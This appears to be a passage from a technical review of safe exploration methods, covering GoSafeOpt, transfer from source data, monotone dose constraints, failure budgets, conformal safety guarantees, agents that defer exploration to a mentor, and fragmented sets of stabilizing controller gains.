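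For a global trial to succeed, the robot must stay close to states it has already passed through in safe trials. Sukhija and colleagues argue that the best policies often meet this condition because they tend to visit much the same states as other safe policies. GoSafeOpt can therefore cross a gap between controller settings if the resulting movements are similar. If the best policy takes the robot through states that no safe trial has come near, the algorithm will interrupt every trial of that policy and never establish that it is safe.

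### Tests on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues first simulated a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a target position. The algorithms tuned two settings, and the state had six variables, too many for GoSafe. A grid search, possible only in simulation, showed two separate safe regions. Each algorithm had 20 runs of 200 trials.

GoSafeOpt found the second region and ended within 0.007 of the best grid search result. SafeOpt barely improved on its seed, which already included a nearly optimal policy for the region it could explore, so more trials would not have helped it much.

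On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe (about four in 4,000 were unsafe), compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. All the unsafe trials happened during local exploration, so the backup policies worked in every global trial. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. A larger β could have prevented GoSafeOpt's failures but would have slowed the search.

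In a second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path quickly and accurately. The task had four settings to tune and seven state variables. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger numbers of settings. Neither algorithm had an unsafe trial in 20 runs. A method that permits failures earned a reward similar to GoSafeOpt's but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

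In the hardware test, a real arm had to follow a path near a wall. The algorithms tuned three stiffness settings, each between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, starting from 0.6. Each algorithm had three runs of 50 trials. GoSafeOpt again found a better controller than SafeOptSwarm, and the arm did not hit the wall under either algorithm. In one of the global trials, the arm moved towards the wall until a backup policy steered it away.

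This test is weaker evidence that the algorithm can cross a gap. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real task had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have explored a single region faster. For two of the three settings, it chose 1.2, the highest value allowed. Three runs also provide little evidence about rare failures. If trials were independent, a method that failed 2% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 150 trials without a failure.

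The experiments also used shortcuts that give up the optimality guarantee. One was a simpler boundary condition that stops more trials than necessary. Another switched to global exploration after a fixed number of local trials, without waiting for the certified set to stop growing. In a small example with two safe regions, switching after five local trials found the better region sooner than switching after ten. With only one local trial between rounds of ten global ones, the search had too few backup policies and got stuck at a poor solution.

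GoSafeOpt is three years old, but newer methods such as CoLSAFE-MDP and the one in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* still search without interrupting trials. Other researchers have looked for knowledge that would show distant options are safe before anyone tries them.

### Why a standard model rejects distant options

Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, calculated how far from its data a Gaussian process can certify anything. They considered kernels whose correlation fades towards zero with distance. Suppose the searcher has N results, scaled to have a variance of about 1, and the kernel value between a new option and every past trial is at most c. The model's probability that the new option is safe is then at most

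Φ( (N·c/s² − h) / √(v − N·c²/s²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, s² is the noise variance, h is the safety threshold and v is the prior variance. Far from the data, c approaches zero. With a prior mean of zero and a threshold of zero, the probability is then 50%, far below what a safe search requires.

Their example uses ten trials, a noise variance of 0.01 and a β of 2. The search cannot certify any option more than about 0.56 from the data, so it misses the second safe region, which is more than 0.7 away.

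This bound applies to a given amount of data and loosens as trials accumulate. With 100 trials and the same kernel, the formula gives a distance of about 0.72. The bound describes the worst case, however, and Li and colleagues found that the models' actual reach was shorter.

### A second seed

The simplest remedy is to start with a safe option in each region. In the two-region example, a second seed at x = 7 would let SafeOpt reach the best option at x = 8 without any interrupted trials. The method needs no change, because the theory already allows for several seeds.

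However, an expert must supply safe data from several distinct regions, which Li and colleagues consider a practical obstacle to using safe learning. The expert must also be right that the data are safe. If the second seed were x = 5.8, where the true margin is −0.2, the first trial there would fail. The algorithm assumes seeds are safe and has no earlier data nearby that could reveal the mistake.

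### Data from related tasks

An engineer who has already tested one engine may know a good deal about the next one in the series. Simulations can also provide useful data, including data on settings that would be dangerous in reality. Li and colleagues used this kind of information to certify distant options. They call the earlier system the source and the new one the target.

Their main method models the target's safety function as the source's function plus a difference, each with its own Gaussian process. With enough source data near a distant option, the searcher knows the source's value there quite precisely, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the difference between the two systems. Suppose the source's value at that option is 1.5 above the threshold, and the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. With β = 2, the lower end of the interval is 0.3 above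 the threshold, so the search may try the option. With β = 3, it is 0.3 below, so the search cannot try it. Requiring high confidence can therefore keep the search out of the second region even when good source data exist.

Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions with several safe regions. They aimed to learn the function throughout the safe area, so they did not measure how good a solution each method found. The table shows the average number of regions in which each method made at least one trial.

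| Method | Random functions, one input | Random functions, two inputs | Branin test function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from source data (main version) | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Prior learned from source data | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| No source data | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

The transfer method reached more regions and still wrongly classified only a small share of options as safe. However, Li and colleagues kept only test problems in which the target had at least two safe regions, each matching a safe region in the source. The results show that transfer can work when the source is informative about the far side, but they do not show how often real sources are informative.

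Li and colleagues also used data from real engines, where they could not count separate regions. On one engine problem with two inputs, the search without source data eventually covered the whole safe area too, so there was probably no gap to cross, and transfer mainly saved trials. On another problem, with 13 inputs, a more flexible transfer model was at first overconfident about safety. They think the model had too many parameters for the available data.

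They expect the outcome to depend on the model when the source and target are unrelated. Some models can learn to ignore the source, and the search then does about as well as one without source data, while others cannot ignore it and so model the target poorly.

A source that is accurate near the seed but wrong far from it is more dangerous. Suppose two engines behave alike at low speed, where the search begins, but the new one overheats at high speed. The early trials would agree with the source data and make the model more confident in the relationship between the engines, but they would not reveal the problem at high speed. In the numerical example above, the option would be unsafe if the new system's value were more than 1.5 below the source's. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the model gives this a probability of 0.6%. If the true standard deviation were 1.2, the probability would be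 about 11%.

### Learned priors and long-range kernels

Source data can also shape the prior, as Rothfuss and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the method learns the model's parameters from the source data in advance and then keeps them fixed.

The table shows that this version rarely left its first region. Li and colleagues found the result surprising and suggested that one source task may not have been enough. Learning a prior usually takes several tasks, because it is impossible to tell from one task which features are shared and which are specific to it. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a prior learned from many tasks could do.

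With a sufficiently favourable prior, a search can count distant options as safe without any trials near them. If the prior mean is at least β prior standard deviations above the threshold, every option counts as safe until the data suggest otherwise. Li and colleagues exclude the equivalent case, a threshold far below a prior mean of zero, because a safety test that everything passes is useless. A learned prior would have to be favourable only where the earlier tasks justify it. If it were too favourable elsewhere, the search could make an unsafe trial before it had any data to correct the mistake.

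Some kernels also connect distant options directly. Li and colleagues mention the cosine kernel, whose correlation rises and falls periodically without fading. If safety really repeats this way, a good result at one option certifies another a full period away. Linear and polynomial kernels have long-range structure too. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) describes a 2021 method by Amani and colleagues that repeats trials at the seed until those results alone certify a much larger set, including the best safe option. The method needs careful assumptions about the seed and mainly suits simple kernels such as linear and polynomial ones.

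Measurement error grows quickly in such forecasts. Suppose safety is a straight line, and the searcher measures it at x = 0 and x = 1 with an error of up to 0.1 each time. The forecast for x = 10 is ten times the second value minus nine times the first, so it can be wrong by up to 1.9. Repeating the measurements at 0 and 1 reduces this error, but it cannot reveal a bend between 1 and 10 that could make x = 10 unsafe.

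### When safety changes in only one direction

For many drugs, toxicity only rises with the dose. Losalka and Scarlett showed that one such fact can remove the problem of separate safe regions. They assumed that safety never improves as one variable s increases from 0 to 1, and that s = 0 is safe for all values of the other variables. In a drug trial, s could be the dose, and the other variables could describe the patient.

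With these assumptions and a continuous safety function, every safe option is reachable. If a dose is safe for a patient, so are all lower doses. The search can therefore start from zero for each type of patient and raise the dose gradually without crossing an unsafe range. In effect, the assumptions provide a seed for every combination of the other variables.

For each type of patient, the algorithm finds the highest dose whose pessimistic toxicity estimate is within the limit. It then tries the most uncertain of these doses. With common kernels, its estimate of the safe set becomes as accurate as desired given enough trials, so the certification loss shrinks towards zero.

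Losalka and Scarlett tested this on a simulated trial in which toxicity depended on dose times age. On their scale, the highest safe dose was about 0.44 for an age of 1 and 0.22 for an age of 2. Their algorithm found the limit almost exactly without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt found the safe doses about equally well, so the main advantages of their algorithm in this test were its simplicity and stronger guarantees.

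A drug's benefit may peak at a moderate dose while its toxicity keeps rising, especially when drugs are combined. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, therefore let the reward take any shape within limits and required a change in one direction only for safety. They measured regret against the best safe option anywhere, rather than the best one the search could reach. With common kernels, the average regret per trial falls towards zero as the number of trials grows.

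The result also requires an upper limit on how fast the reward can rise with s and a lower limit on how fast toxicity rises. Suppose the searcher knows toxicity only to within 0.1. If toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, the highest dose the search can certify is at most 0.2 below the true limit. If the reward rises by at most 2 per unit, the certification loss is at most 0.4. If toxicity were nearly flat, the same measurement error could leave a much wider range of safe doses uncertified.

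In a simulated trial of two drugs, the new algorithm tried no unsafe doses, and most of the doses it tried were close to the best ones. A version of SafeOpt with separate reward and safety functions also identified good doses eventually, but it kept trying poor ones near the safety limit. In a real clinical trial, each poor dose would mean worse treatment for a participant.

Toxicity rises with the dose by design in both drug simulations, so they do not test what happens when that assumption is wrong, though the algorithms' rules give some indication. The 2022 algorithm checks the toxicity interval of each positive dose before trying it, so a hidden peak in toxicity at a moderate dose would not necessarily cause an unsafe trial. But at the end it classifies every dose below the highest certified one as safe, including any at the peak. The 2024 algorithm does this during the search as well,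 so it may try a dose below the highest certified one even if that dose would fail the check on its own. If s = 0 is unsafe for some type of patient, either algorithm can cause harm at its first trial with such a patient.

### When neither approach works

Interruption requires time between the first sign of danger and the harm, and a way back to a safe state. Losalka and Scarlett point out that a doctor may be unable to change a drug dose after giving it. Electrical stimulation that triggers a seizure as soon as it begins would leave no time to interrupt it.

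GoSafeOpt's boundary condition limits how far the system can move between measurements. In the earlier example, the backup policy had a margin of 3 and Lₓ was 2, so the condition fails even at the stored state if the system can move more than 1.5 between measurements. The algorithm would then interrupt every global trial at the first measurement and never learn anything about the far side. Interruption also fails if the harm does not show in the measured state, as with slow damage to an organ.

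Outside knowledge can help in some of these cases. A doctor cannot take back a dose, but data from a closely related drug may show beforehand that the dose is safe. Where knowledge is missing, being able to interrupt a trial can also help. An engineer who knows nothing about an unusual set of controller settings may still be able to try it, as long as the robot stays near familiar states.

A dose of a drug that works in an entirely new way cannot be undone, older drugs are a poor guide to its effects, and its toxicity may not rise steadily with the dose. The searcher could still assume some relationship to an older drug and calculate a confidence interval from it, but δ covers only the uncertainty within the model, not the chance that the assumed relationship is false. Without better grounds for that assumption, the searcher must either promise only the best solution that safe search can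 reach or accept an unknown risk of harm.

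## The view that some failures are worth their cost

Accepting a risk of harm can be sensible when the harm is small. A child learning to ride a bicycle falls many times, and a factory that wants to drill faster can accept a few broken drill bits. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) give both examples in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*. They argue that a safe search does badly in such cases because it does not use the failures that could be tolerated, and so misses better safe regions outside the one where it began.

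If a failure only aborts one run, the loss happens once, but a better solution helps every time someone uses it. A failure also shows where the limit really is, which a safe search may never reveal. The searcher can also manage with weaker assumptions, because a wrong model leads to some aborted runs and then to a better model. Marco and colleagues accept that none of this holds where a failure could kill someone.

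### Weighting improvement by the chance of safety

One common method, constrained expected improvement, gives every option a score and tries the option with the highest one:

score(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)] · P(g(x) ≥ h)

Here f⁺ is the best reward from any safe trial so far. The expectation is the average amount by which x would beat f⁺, counting zero if it falls short, and P(g(x) ≥ h) is the model's probability that x is safe. Until the search finds a safe option, it uses only this probability, so it doesn't need a safe seed.

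Suppose an option near the seed has an expected improvement of 0.1 and a 95% chance of being safe. Another option, beyond a hazardous gap, has an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 50% chance of being safe. Multiplying each improvement by its chance of being safe gives scores of 0.095 and 0.25, so the search tries the distant option. A safe search with β = 2 requires about a 98% chance of being safe, so it could try neither.

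In the eleven-dimensional path-following task of Sukhija and colleagues, constrained expected improvement found a better controller than SafeOptSwarm by permitting failures, but it averaged more than 15 unsafe trials. GoSafeOpt achieved the same reward with no unsafe trials by using interruption. The case for accepting failures is therefore weak where someone can monitor a trial and stop it in time. Constrained expected improvement needs only the result of each trial, so it also works where nobody can monitor and stop trials.

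*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to crashes that leave no measurements. Its model uses the measured safety value after a success, but after a crash it uses only the fact that the value was on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is unknown, the model estimates it from the same data.

They tested this version on three standard functions, with a constraint that split the options into equal blocks that alternated between safe and unsafe. Each method had 100 trials, and they repeated every experiment 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of trials that were safe. PIBU is an earlier method that expands the safe area locally and learns only whether each trial passed or failed.

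| Method | 2 settings | 6 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 100 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| PIBU | 96 | 81 | 86 |
| Crash version | 79 | 69 | 78 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 75 | 48 | 93 |

SafeOpt never left its first region. PIBU missed better regions in the problems with two and six settings, though it did about as well as the crash version with ten. With two settings, constrained expected improvement failed most often of these four methods and found the best solutions. With six, it failed in about half of its trials and found worse solutions than the crash version, which failed in less than a third. With ten, it failed least often and found better solutions than the crash version. Leaving the first region required some failures, but more failures beyond that did not reliably lead to a better solution.

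The team also used the crash version on a real four-legged robot, tuning four gains to make it jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current shuts down the motors, so the robot lands badly. Ten of the 50 trials failed, at some of the highest gains. The best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 after extensive manual tuning. Measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres, the improvement is about a third.

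The best jump drew about 7% less current than the estimated shutdown level, and most of the high jumps came from settings close to those that failed. The failures seem to have reduced the certification loss by helping the search work near the edge of the safe settings, rather than helping it cross into a new region. The robot experiment did not include a safe search, so it does not show how much of the improvement required failures.

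### Spending a fixed budget of failures

Constrained expected improvement has no limit on failures. The method of Marco, von Rohr and colleagues is given a budget of failures and a budget of trials. Before each trial, it uses what remains of each budget to set ρ, the required probability of safety. If ρ is above 0.5, the search considers only options that meet it. If ρ is lower, the search may jump anywhere, and it scores each option by multiplying its probability of safety by a measure of how likely the reward is to cross its estimated best value near that option.

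The rule for updating ρ uses z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ:

z_new = z + (z_safe − z) · F/n + (z_risk − z) · n/(2r)

F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise, n is the number of failures still allowed, and r is the number of trials left. The targets z_safe and z_risk correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A failure raises ρ, and raises it more when few failures are still allowed. Between failures, ρ drifts down, faster when many are still allowed.

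Suppose ρ is 0.10 and a trial fails with 90 trials to go. If nine failures remain in the budget, ρ rises only to about 0.18 and the search can keep jumping, but if one remains, ρ rises to 0.99. Once the budget is empty, the search keeps ρ at 0.99. It can still fail after that, because an option with a 99% chance of being safe is sometimes unsafe, and the model's probabilities may be wrong.

Marco and colleagues tested the method on two functions with many separate unsafe areas, allowing 100 trials and 10 failures. The rival methods had to stop when their budget ran out. One of them, PESC, chooses trials by how much they would reveal about where the best safe option is. Regret is the shortfall from the function's best value, averaged over 50 runs.

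| Method | Regret, 6 settings | Safe trials | Regret, 10 settings | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-aware search | 0.09 | 90 | 0.70 | 28 |
| PESC | 0.14 | 61 | 0.74 | 16 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 0.33 | 68 | 0.75 | 15 |

With ten settings, constrained expected improvement made only 15 safe trials, so it must have used up its ten failures after about 25 trials. The budget-aware search spread its failures out and so had more trials in which to learn, but with ten settings this made little difference to the solution. With six settings, its lead over PESC was small compared with the variation between runs.

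The budget-aware search also found the best solutions in two practical tasks. One was compressing a neural network to under 15 kilobytes, with 5 failures allowed in 20 trials. The other was balancing a simulated pole on a cart, with 15 allowed in 100. An oversized network wastes some computing time, and someone has to reset a fallen pole. Each task had only one failure budget, so these tests compare ways of using the allowed failures but do not show how much a larger budget would improve the solution.

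*Adaptive Budgeted Multi-Armed Bandits for IoT with Dynamic Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a method for choosing from a fixed list of options. In theory, its total regret over T trials grows no faster than √(T ln T), and its number of violations grows only as ln T, which doubles when T goes from a thousand to a million. The method explicitly allows violations at the start and then shrinks the allowance to zero.

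*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) gives a limit in the other direction. It measures violation by how far the choices overshoot the constraint, added up over the run, rather than by the number of failures. If this total may not exceed V on average, and the constraint measurements have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least

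(T/4) · exp(−4V²/(σ²T))

With 10,000 rounds, σ = 1 and an allowance of 50, regret is at least 0.092 per round. Raising the allowance to 100 lowers this minimum to 0.0046, a twentieth as much. If the allowance V grows only in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, the minimum regret per round never falls.

This is compatible with the bandit result. The lower bound comes from two situations whose constraints differ so slightly that noise hides which one is real. In a fixed list, each unsafe option exceeds the limit by a fixed amount, so repeated trials eventually reveal the excess.

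### Holding the failure rate at a chosen level

A budget still relies on a model to predict which options are risky. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces Safe-BOCP, a method whose safety guarantee does not depend on that model. The searcher chooses α, the largest share of trials that may be unsafe, and Safe-BOCP stays within that limit whatever the shape of the safety function.

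Safe-BOCP chooses trials in the same way as SafeOpt but resets the confidence multiplier β after each one. It uses online conformal prediction, a technique that widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often the model has been wrong. The algorithm keeps a running number e, the excess of failures over the target, and updates it by

e_new = e + η · (F − α′)

where F is again 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is a working target slightly stricter than α. It then sets β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2), treating any e below 0 as 0. When e reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the safe seed qualifies.

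In a run of 50 trials with α = 0.3, η = 2 and e starting at 0, α′ is about 0.276. At first β is 0, so the search may try any option whose predicted value is at or above the threshold, even if it has only a 50% chance of being safe. Some of these options may lie beyond a gap. One failure raises e to 1.45 and sends the search back to the seed. After a safe trial there, e is 0.90 and β is 1.6. A second safe trial lowers β to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0.

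Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees:

- **Exact measurements of safety.** The share of unsafe trials by the end of the run is at most α, for any safety function and any α above zero.
- **Noisy measurements.** The share is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, if the noise is independent between trials and the searcher knows an upper limit on the probability of large errors.

For exact measurements, the proof uses the fact that the algorithm tries only the seed, which cannot fail, whenever e reaches 1. So e can never rise much above 1, the number of failures can't far exceed the working target, and α′ allows for the difference. With noisy measurements, the algorithm also counts a trial as a failure if its measured value is only slightly above the threshold. For 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and Gaussian noise, the measured value must be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the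 threshold to avoid being counted as a failure.

The proofs limit the failure rate but don't guarantee the quality of the solution. In a simulated problem with one setting, 20 trials and α = 0.1, SafeOpt, given the right kernel and a valid norm bound, reached about 83% of the best possible value without a failure. Safe-BOCP reached 84.5%, so allowing two failures in 20 trials gained about 1.5 percentage points.

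The difference was larger when the kernel was wrong. In runs of 50 trials with α = 0.3, Safe-BOCP reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20 and stayed within its limit. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25, and more than 30% of its trials by then had been unsafe. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3 improved Safe-BOCP's solution each time, because the search spent less time confined to the seed.

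Zhang and colleagues also recommended films to ten users, counting any rating below 4 out of 5 as a failure. A summary from King's College London reports that SafeOpt missed its safety requirement in this test, while Safe-BOCP kept the share of failures within each target. In a simulated chemical reactor, Safe-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large enough to make it very cautious.

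Safe-BOCP counts every failure equally, so a rate of 0.1 over 1,000 trials permits 100 failures of any severity. Its guarantee would also no longer hold if a failure damaged the machine so badly that the seed settings stopped working, because the algorithm could no longer fall back on them.

### When crossing pays

Whether to cross a gap depends on four quantities: the chance p of finding a better region, the gain G from finding it, the expected number of failures n, and the cost c of each failure. Crossing pays when

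p · G > n · c

In the earlier example with two safe regions, the best option on the seed's side is worth 0.5 per use and the best one on the far side is worth 1. If someone will use the result 1,000 times, G is 500. Suppose an attempt to cross has a 30% chance of success and leads to 15 failures on average. The expected gain is then 150, so crossing is worthwhile if each failure loses less than 10, the value of 20 uses of the current solution.

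G is the gain over the best alternative, not over the starting point. On the robot arm, constrained expected improvement earned about the same reward as GoSafeOpt, so its gain over GoSafeOpt was close to zero and did not justify its failures. The same failures may well have been worthwhile compared with using SafeOptSwarm.

Constrained expected improvement multiplies a chance by a gain, as the left side of the rule does, but has no cost term. The searcher can add one by subtracting c times the probability of failure from each score. In the example with scores of 0.095 and 0.25, the distant option still scores higher as long as c is less than about 0.34.

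Nobody knows p or G in advance. Smoothness can put an upper limit on G, as it limited the separation loss in the two-region example to about 6 per use. Such a limit can show that a crossing is not worthwhile, but it cannot show that one is.

The rule changes when one failure ends the search. Suppose each trial beyond the gap has a 10% chance of finding the better region, a 30% chance of failing, and a 60% chance of doing neither. If the searcher can recover from failures, it can continue until it succeeds, failing three times on average. Crossing the gap is then worthwhile if the loss from each failure is less than 167.

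If the first failure destroys the machine, the searcher has only a 25% chance of succeeding before that happens. Crossing is therefore worth a quarter of 1,000, or 250, while staying with the current solution is worth 500. Ten times as many uses would make the gain ten times larger. The loss from a recoverable failure would stay the same, but the loss from a fatal one would also be ten times larger, so crossing would still be worth only half as much as staying.

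### Agents that must try everything

To use this rule, the searcher must know which failures are final. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the common assumption that no failure is final. It studies agents that receive rewards between 0 and 1 and cannot rule out any environment with computable probabilities.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its behaviour approaches, with probability 1, the best value still attainable from its current position. Because the comparison is only with what is still attainable, an agent at the bottom of a pit is optimal if nothing it could do there would be better.

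Their main theorem applies to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment with no "heaven", meaning no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. A similar theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall only has to approach zero on average over time.

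The proof resembles the one about the reachable set, but the alternative world it constructs is one where something the agent has stopped trying would have excellent results.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. Another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but there one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever.
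3. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, and its guarantee covers both. It must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further attempt.
4. If the course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero. With ε = 0.01, it is below 1% after 500 attempts.

Agents with this guarantee exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues show that Inq and two weakly optimal agents try everything in this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

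The theorem shows that an agent cannot stay safe forever if it keeps exploring until it is certain to have missed nothing, in a world where destruction remains possible. It does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to a search that continues without limit, not to one that stops after ten broken drill bits.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but may begin to give 1 at some unknown time. At the start, a Bayesian agent does better by testing the second action once. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls below 1%. By the agent's own estimate, another test would lower its expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.46, so it stops exploring, even though it may miss something better.

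### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise does what looks best. They prove that the probability of asking falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that rewards in the far future count for little.

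Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help in about 7% of steps. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own predictions, because the mentor controls only its exploration.

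Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added protection for those steps. Their agent selects possible models of the world, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. The agent asks the mentor to act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

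Two results concern performance. In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. With probability at least

1 − (1 − b)/(c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its life, unless the mentor chooses the action. Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The constant c compares this with its probability for a second model, identical until E happens and with zero reward forever afterwards. If b is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

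The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's set of models and always gives some minimum reward. The set must also include a version of the world that detects E. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, then b = 0.99 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires b = 0.99999. Watching the mentor for a long time first would help by raising the probability the agent assigns to the true model. The agent is an idealization, since its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

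The agent can still improve on its mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But Cohen and Hutter do not promise the best attainable performance. They note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, and they describe the strongest achievable form of optimality as an open problem.

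The mentor plays much the same role as the safe seed in SafeOpt. As b approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches zero, provided that the agent's models can represent which actions those are. The agent can learn what lies beyond a hazardous gap if the mentor sometimes crosses it. Otherwise, an agent that is pessimistic enough almost certainly won't cross either, and the separation loss remains.

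## How often good solutions are really cut off

A hazardous gap matters only if a better solution lies beyond it, and nobody has measured how often this happens in real problems. The most precise evidence comes from control theory, where researchers can prove how many separate safe regions certain systems have. Baumann and colleagues cited the separate safe regions of some linear systems as a reason for developing GoSafe. A few experiments also provide evidence, because the shape of their safe set is known or can be worked out.

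### Controllers that measure everything

In a linear system, the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u holds the controller's commands. The simplest kind of controller multiplies its measurements, y = Cx, by a matrix of gains K to get u. The state then changes at the rate (A + BKC)x. If every eigenvalue of A + BKC has a negative real part, disturbances die out and the system is stable. Each matrix K is an option, and it counts as safe if it stabilizes the system.

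If the controller measures the whole state (so C is the identity matrix) and the designer can choose every gain freely, the stabilizing gains form a single region. Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, give a short proof:

1. A gain matrix K stabilizes the system exactly when some positive definite matrix P satisfies (A + BK)P + P(A + BK)ᵀ = −I.
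2. With R = KP, this becomes AP + BR + PAᵀ + RᵀBᵀ = −I, which is linear in R and P.
3. The solutions (R, P) with P positive definite form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it.
4. Every point on that line gives a stabilizing gain K = RP⁻¹, and K changes continuously along it. A safe path therefore links any two stabilizing gains.

The separation loss is zero for these systems, whatever the reward. A certification loss is still possible, because the proof gives no lower bound on the safety margin along the path.

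Gaps can appear when the controller measures less. In one of Feng and Lavaei's examples, a system with three states has only one measurement and one gain, k. The system is stable when k is between about −7.0 and −5.9 or below about −14.2, but not in between. They prove that a controllable system with n states and a single gain has at most n/2 safe regions, rounded up.

### Controllers that each see a part

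Power grids and teams of robots often use decentralized control, in which each local controller uses only some of the measurements, so the designer must fix many entries of K at zero. Feng and Lavaei constructed chains of n states, each affecting only its neighbours, where the number of safe regions grows exponentially with n. The middle column of the table gives the minimum number of regions when the coefficients are chosen to produce many. The last column gives a lower bound on the average number when the coefficients are random.

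| States | Regions, chosen coefficients | Average regions, random coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 5 | at least 2.25 |
| 10 | at least 89 | at least 25.6 |
| 20 | at least 10,946 | at least 1,478 |

These chains are unusual because only the first state has any damping of its own, so the others would not settle without the interactions between neighbours. A broader theorem covers every pattern of interactions that includes such a chain, but proves only that, when the size of the gains is limited, some coefficients produce exponentially many regions. Feng and Lavaei also prove that enough damping merges all the regions, whatever the pattern. Their results show how fragmented a safe set can be, but not how fragmented the safe set of a typical machine is. In *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019), Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi constructed similar cases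 for systems that change in discrete time steps.

In a two-state example from Feng and Lavaei, a gap between stable regions keeps gradient descent from reaching the best solution. The system has two gains, k₁ and k₂, and is stable exactly when (k₁ + 0.5)(k₂ + 0.5) is positive, so the gains must both be above −0.5 or both below it. The objective to minimize combines deviations from the target with control effort. Its lowest value is 12.88 in the upper region and 18.08 in the lower one. Gradient descent from k₁ = k₂ = −2 ended at 18.08. The separation loss from that start is 5.20, so the lowest value in the seed's region is 40% above the lowest overall.

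The lower region could have contained the better solution under a different objective. When the controller measures the whole state, every stabilizing gain is the unique optimum for some quadratic objective. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the number of regions how much performance is lost to the gaps between them.

A good model can sometimes get around the gaps. When Feng and Lavaei minimized a damped version of the cost from the same start, the calculation reached gains in the upper region with a true cost of 13.44, 4% above the best. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) describes a four-state system with at least five regions, where 1,000 random starts led to five different local optima. The inferior solutions had all disappeared by the time the damping reached about 0.2. Both calculations used known system matrices. Trying the same sequence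 of gains on the undamped machine could make it unstable.

### Two regions that mirror each other

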